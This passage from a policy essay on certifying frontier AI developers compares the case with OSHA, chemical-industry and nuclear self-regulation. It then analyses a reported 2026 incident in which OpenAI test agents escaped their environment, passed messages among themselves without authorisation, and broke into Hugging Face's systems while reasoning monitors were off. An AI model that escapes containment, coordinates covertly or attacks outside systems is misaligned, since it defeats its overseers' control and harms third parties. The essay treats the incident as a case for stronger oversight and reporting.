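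In practice members rarely had to leave. GAO looked at the 30 member workplaces where employees had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of them stay until their next scheduled review and put five on conditional status. Another five left voluntarily, and OSHA had not finished investigating the other three. One member that stayed had three separate deaths. Another stayed at the top level after inspectors found seven serious violations connected with a death. A death does not prove that a workplace is badly run, but the programme's files contained no record that officials had considered whether any of the 30 should remain.

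GAO also found that 12% of members had at least one three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average in 2007. One member had a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4.

The officials who decided whether to keep a member also had targets for recruiting new ones. OSHA's national office gave each region a yearly number of workplaces to approve, and membership more than doubled, from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. Officials got no credit toward these targets for removing a bad member, though GAO does not claim that the targets made them lenient. By 2008, almost 200 members were federal workplaces, including post offices and military depots. Seven were OSHA's own offices, which the agency might have had to expel.

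After the review, OSHA's acting head told regional administrators in August 2009 to improve their procedures and oversight of the programme (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). The members' association welcomed GAO's recommendations. EHS Today's *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP* also quotes an earlier GAO review, in which employers and employees at nine workplaces said that injuries had fallen. Reports from nine workplaces are encouraging but weak evidence for a programme with thousands of members.

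### Safer members or a safer programme?

OSHA officials told GAO that the best measure of the programme was the figure Arbel cites, members' injury rates about 50% below industry averages. Members could have such rates even if the programme prevented no injuries. Suppose half the workplaces in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have six, so the average is four. If only the safer half join, members' rates are already 50% below average when they join.

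The entry rule alone probably does not explain such a large gap. A workplace had to beat its industry's average in only one of the previous three years. If a typical workplace has an even chance of beating the average each year, about seven in eight would qualify. But managers also choose whether to apply, and those who run dangerous workplaces have little reason to invite inspectors in.

The reported rates were also unreliable. For 35% of the members that GAO could check, the reported rate differed from the rate officials found on site. Some employees said managers used the programme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries. OSHA never compared members with similar workplaces outside the programme. It commissioned a survey of members, but only 34% completed it. The 50% figure therefore does not show whether the programme prevented many injuries or very few.

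### The chemical industry's promise

The chemical industry provides better evidence, because American factories must report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners join a voluntary programme. The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after disasters such as the one at Bhopal in India damaged its reputation. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so.

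King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For each year and branch of the industry, they predicted a factory's emissions from its size and judged how dirty it was by the difference between its actual and predicted emissions. When the programme began, members were dirtier than comparable non-members.

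Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace. Comparing only members before and after they joined would have made the programme look like a great success, because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50%. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives no sign that the programme helped members improve, but it is weaker evidence that the programme held them back. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

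The industry later made the programme stricter by replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry representative in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes need pressure from regulators or campaigners and an impartial check on whether members comply.

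### What supports the nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has both of these. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, spend weeks at each American nuclear plant about every two years and grade it. Many team members run similar plants, so they know where to look. The institute keeps its reports confidential, which makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it tells the companies' chief executives how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can cost a company money.

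The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, stands behind the institute. King and Lenox report that the institute twice showed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The institute had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little result. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then told the owner's directors that their managers were to blame, and the company's top executives soon left.

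American reactors have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than they did in 1980, but every company that runs one belongs to the institute, so there are no non-members for comparison. The commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. Inspectors from both bodies missed the severe corrosion in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which workers discovered during repairs in 2002.

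AI developers would find it harder than nuclear companies did to let competitors' engineers inspect them. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, pointed out that regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so they had less to lose by sharing what they knew. Insurance might be easier to copy. An insurer that pays for ordinary accidents has reason to check whether a certificate means anything, although no insurer could cover a global catastrophe.

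### Expelling an important member

A frontier developer would be harder to expel than a warehouse, because officials may rely on its models. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials expect keeping a careless developer in the scheme to cause $40M of harm. If replacing its models would cost them $60M, they are likely to let it stay. They would expel an equally careless developer whose models cost only $2M to replace. The developer they rely on knows this, so the threat of expulsion has little effect on it.

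Expelling a company can also embarrass politicians who have praised it as a model of responsibility. If there are only five members, removing one may make the whole scheme look like a failure.

Smaller penalties are easier to use than withdrawing the whole certificate. The certifier could remove one model from the certificate, reduce the reward by a quarter, or bar the developer from new public contracts while existing ones continue. A panel with no targets for recruiting developers and no use for the developer's products should make the decision. If the panel lets a developer stay certified after a serious incident, it should publish its reasons.

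Suspension should depend on whether the danger continues, so that reporting an incident does not by itself cost a developer the reward.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI held no safety certificate, but the case is useful for working out how a scheme would treat a large member that made serious mistakes and then cooperated.

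OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents had found a way to leave each other messages without OpenAI's authorisation. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

The table combines OpenAI's account with two press reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers Hugging Face's disclosure. The last column applies the 72-hour deadline from the draft criteria.

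| Date | Event | Report due if this counted as a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | By about the end of May |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue | 30 June |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident; it makes repairs and then resumes testing | 8 July |
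| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | None yet, because OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible | None yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 23 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | |

If OpenAI had been certified, it might not have clearly broken any of the six draft criteria. The certificate lists only models that the company releases, so the main model would not have been on it. The outside experts test each model as the company will release it, but OpenAI was running these agents with fewer safeguards. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal setup, attempts to compromise its infrastructure could be more than 100 times rarer, so the experts would probably have seen much safer behaviour.

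OpenAI also announced its involvement a day after discovering it, well within 72 hours. The draft criteria do not specify whether the earlier warnings count as serious incidents, and they penalise only concealment. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board, although another team had seen it in May. This was a bad failure of communication, but not evidence that anyone hid the problem from outsiders.

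The remaining possibility is that OpenAI broke a promise in its safety framework. The third criterion requires a framework to state what the company will stop doing if a safeguard is not ready, but it is unclear whether this covers internal tests. A certifier should also check simpler promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. That allegation concerns later models, and a certifier could check it quickly.

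SB 53 had a similar gap. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The Act also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, which leaves room for argument, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) concludes that the Act did not apply to those hacks.

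OpenAI now wants California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. The draft criteria need the same change, along with these additions:

- The certificate covers every frontier model that the developer runs, including those it never releases.
- The developer monitors every test in which a model can use tools.
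- It reports any escape from a test environment within 72 hours of an employee noticing it, even if nobody suffers harm.
- Staff pause a test if they cannot rule out an escape within 30 minutes. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts.

With these additions, the certifier should have known by about the end of May, and at the latest by 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the certifier would still have needed staff who understood the warning better than OpenAI's did.

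The pause rule might have helped even if the certifier had done nothing. The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Suspension, repayment and investigation

Under the stricter criteria, the certifier would have suspended OpenAI's certificate by 20 July, because the company could not yet show that it had its agents under control. The suspension would have lasted until outside experts confirmed the repairs.

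Suppose the reward is worth $50M a year, or about $137,000 a day. If OpenAI had to repay the reward from the June alert until 20 July, it would owe about $3.2M. If the period began with the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May, it would owe about $7.5M. A better starting date is the day OpenAI first ran such a test without its monitors, because that is when it broke the monitoring condition. If that was a year before 20 July, it would owe the full $50M.

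Repayment only recovers money the developer did not earn. Critics could reasonably say that even $50M would not deter a company of this size, but a heavy fine for an incident it disclosed would discourage other developers from reporting their own. Withdrawal would be justified if an investigation found that managers had lied or knowingly left the monitors off.

Investigators need more freedom than OpenAI gave the three researchers who carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated the terms, gave them six days in its offices, and limited them to one week of a two-month episode. They learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. The logs were so large that the researchers had to use AI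 to read them, and they found that it accepted the agents' explanations too readily. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was probably more important than the part the researchers could study.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them and supporting publication. But a certified developer should agree in advance to let the certifier decide the scope and length of an investigation. METR also wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

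### Measuring whether the scheme works

Comparing all members with all non-members repeats OSHA's mistake. It is better to compare firms that barely passed with firms that barely failed. Suppose the certifier scores applicants out of 100 and the pass mark is 70. Firms that score 69 and 71 are probably very similar, so if those that passed improve faster afterwards, the scheme is a likely reason. The comparison fails if firms can push themselves just over the threshold, as Chinese companies did by relabelling expenses as research. It also reveals little about firms far from the pass mark.

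Another method takes the change in members' conduct after they join and subtracts the change among non-members over the same period. Suppose members gave outside testers an average of 15 days with each model before joining and 25 days afterwards, while non-members went from 10 days to 18. The scheme then probably accounts for only two of the members' ten extra days. The first measurement must predate the government's announcement of the scheme, because developers may improve early to qualify. The method also assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme.

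Anyone judging the scheme by incident counts needs to adjust for better reporting. If a developer has 20 incidents and reports 25% of them, the public sees five. If the scheme then halves incidents to ten but the developer reports 80% of them, the public sees eight and may conclude that safety has worsened.

The certifier can have two teams search the same records separately to estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose the developer's team finds 30 incidents, the outside team finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The outside team found 12 of the developer's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all incidents, there were about 50 in total. The true figure is probably higher, because both teams are likely to notice the most obvious cases.

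METR has documented 44 incidents involving AI agents from major developers. This count is a useful starting point, but a later count would be comparable only if investigators searched equally hard and had the same access.

### Too few developers for statistics

These comparisons work much better with hundreds of factories than with about five frontier developers. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 16 firms in each group to reliably detect a large effect (one standard deviation of the outcome), and about 63 in each group to detect an effect half that size.

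Suppose three of six developers were certified, and all three then behaved better than the other three. Chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. With two certified developers out of five, it would happen one time in ten. If every developer were certified, there would be no uncertified developers to compare them with.

Counting models instead of companies does not help much, because models from the same developer share managers, methods and budgets. If the correlation between models from the same company is 0.8, then 20 models from five developers provide about as much information as six independent ones. An event such as the Hugging Face breach can also make every developer more careful at once, certified or not. Catastrophes are too rare for any comparison to show within a few years whether the scheme had prevented one.

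If the certifier has too few assessors to examine every applicant at once, it could decide the order by lottery, which would make early and late entrants more comparable. With six applicants, though, even a randomized comparison would reveal only very large effects.

A certifier can learn more by measuring particular behaviour many times within each company. It could stage unannounced drills that imitate an agent escaping from a test, and record how long staff take to stop it. Apart from the interruption for repairs, OpenAI took 22 days to stop the runs after the June 2026 alert. If a developer's average time in 20 drills fell from six hours to 20 minutes after it joined, that would be good evidence that its response had improved, but the certifier would still have to ask whether the reward was the reason.
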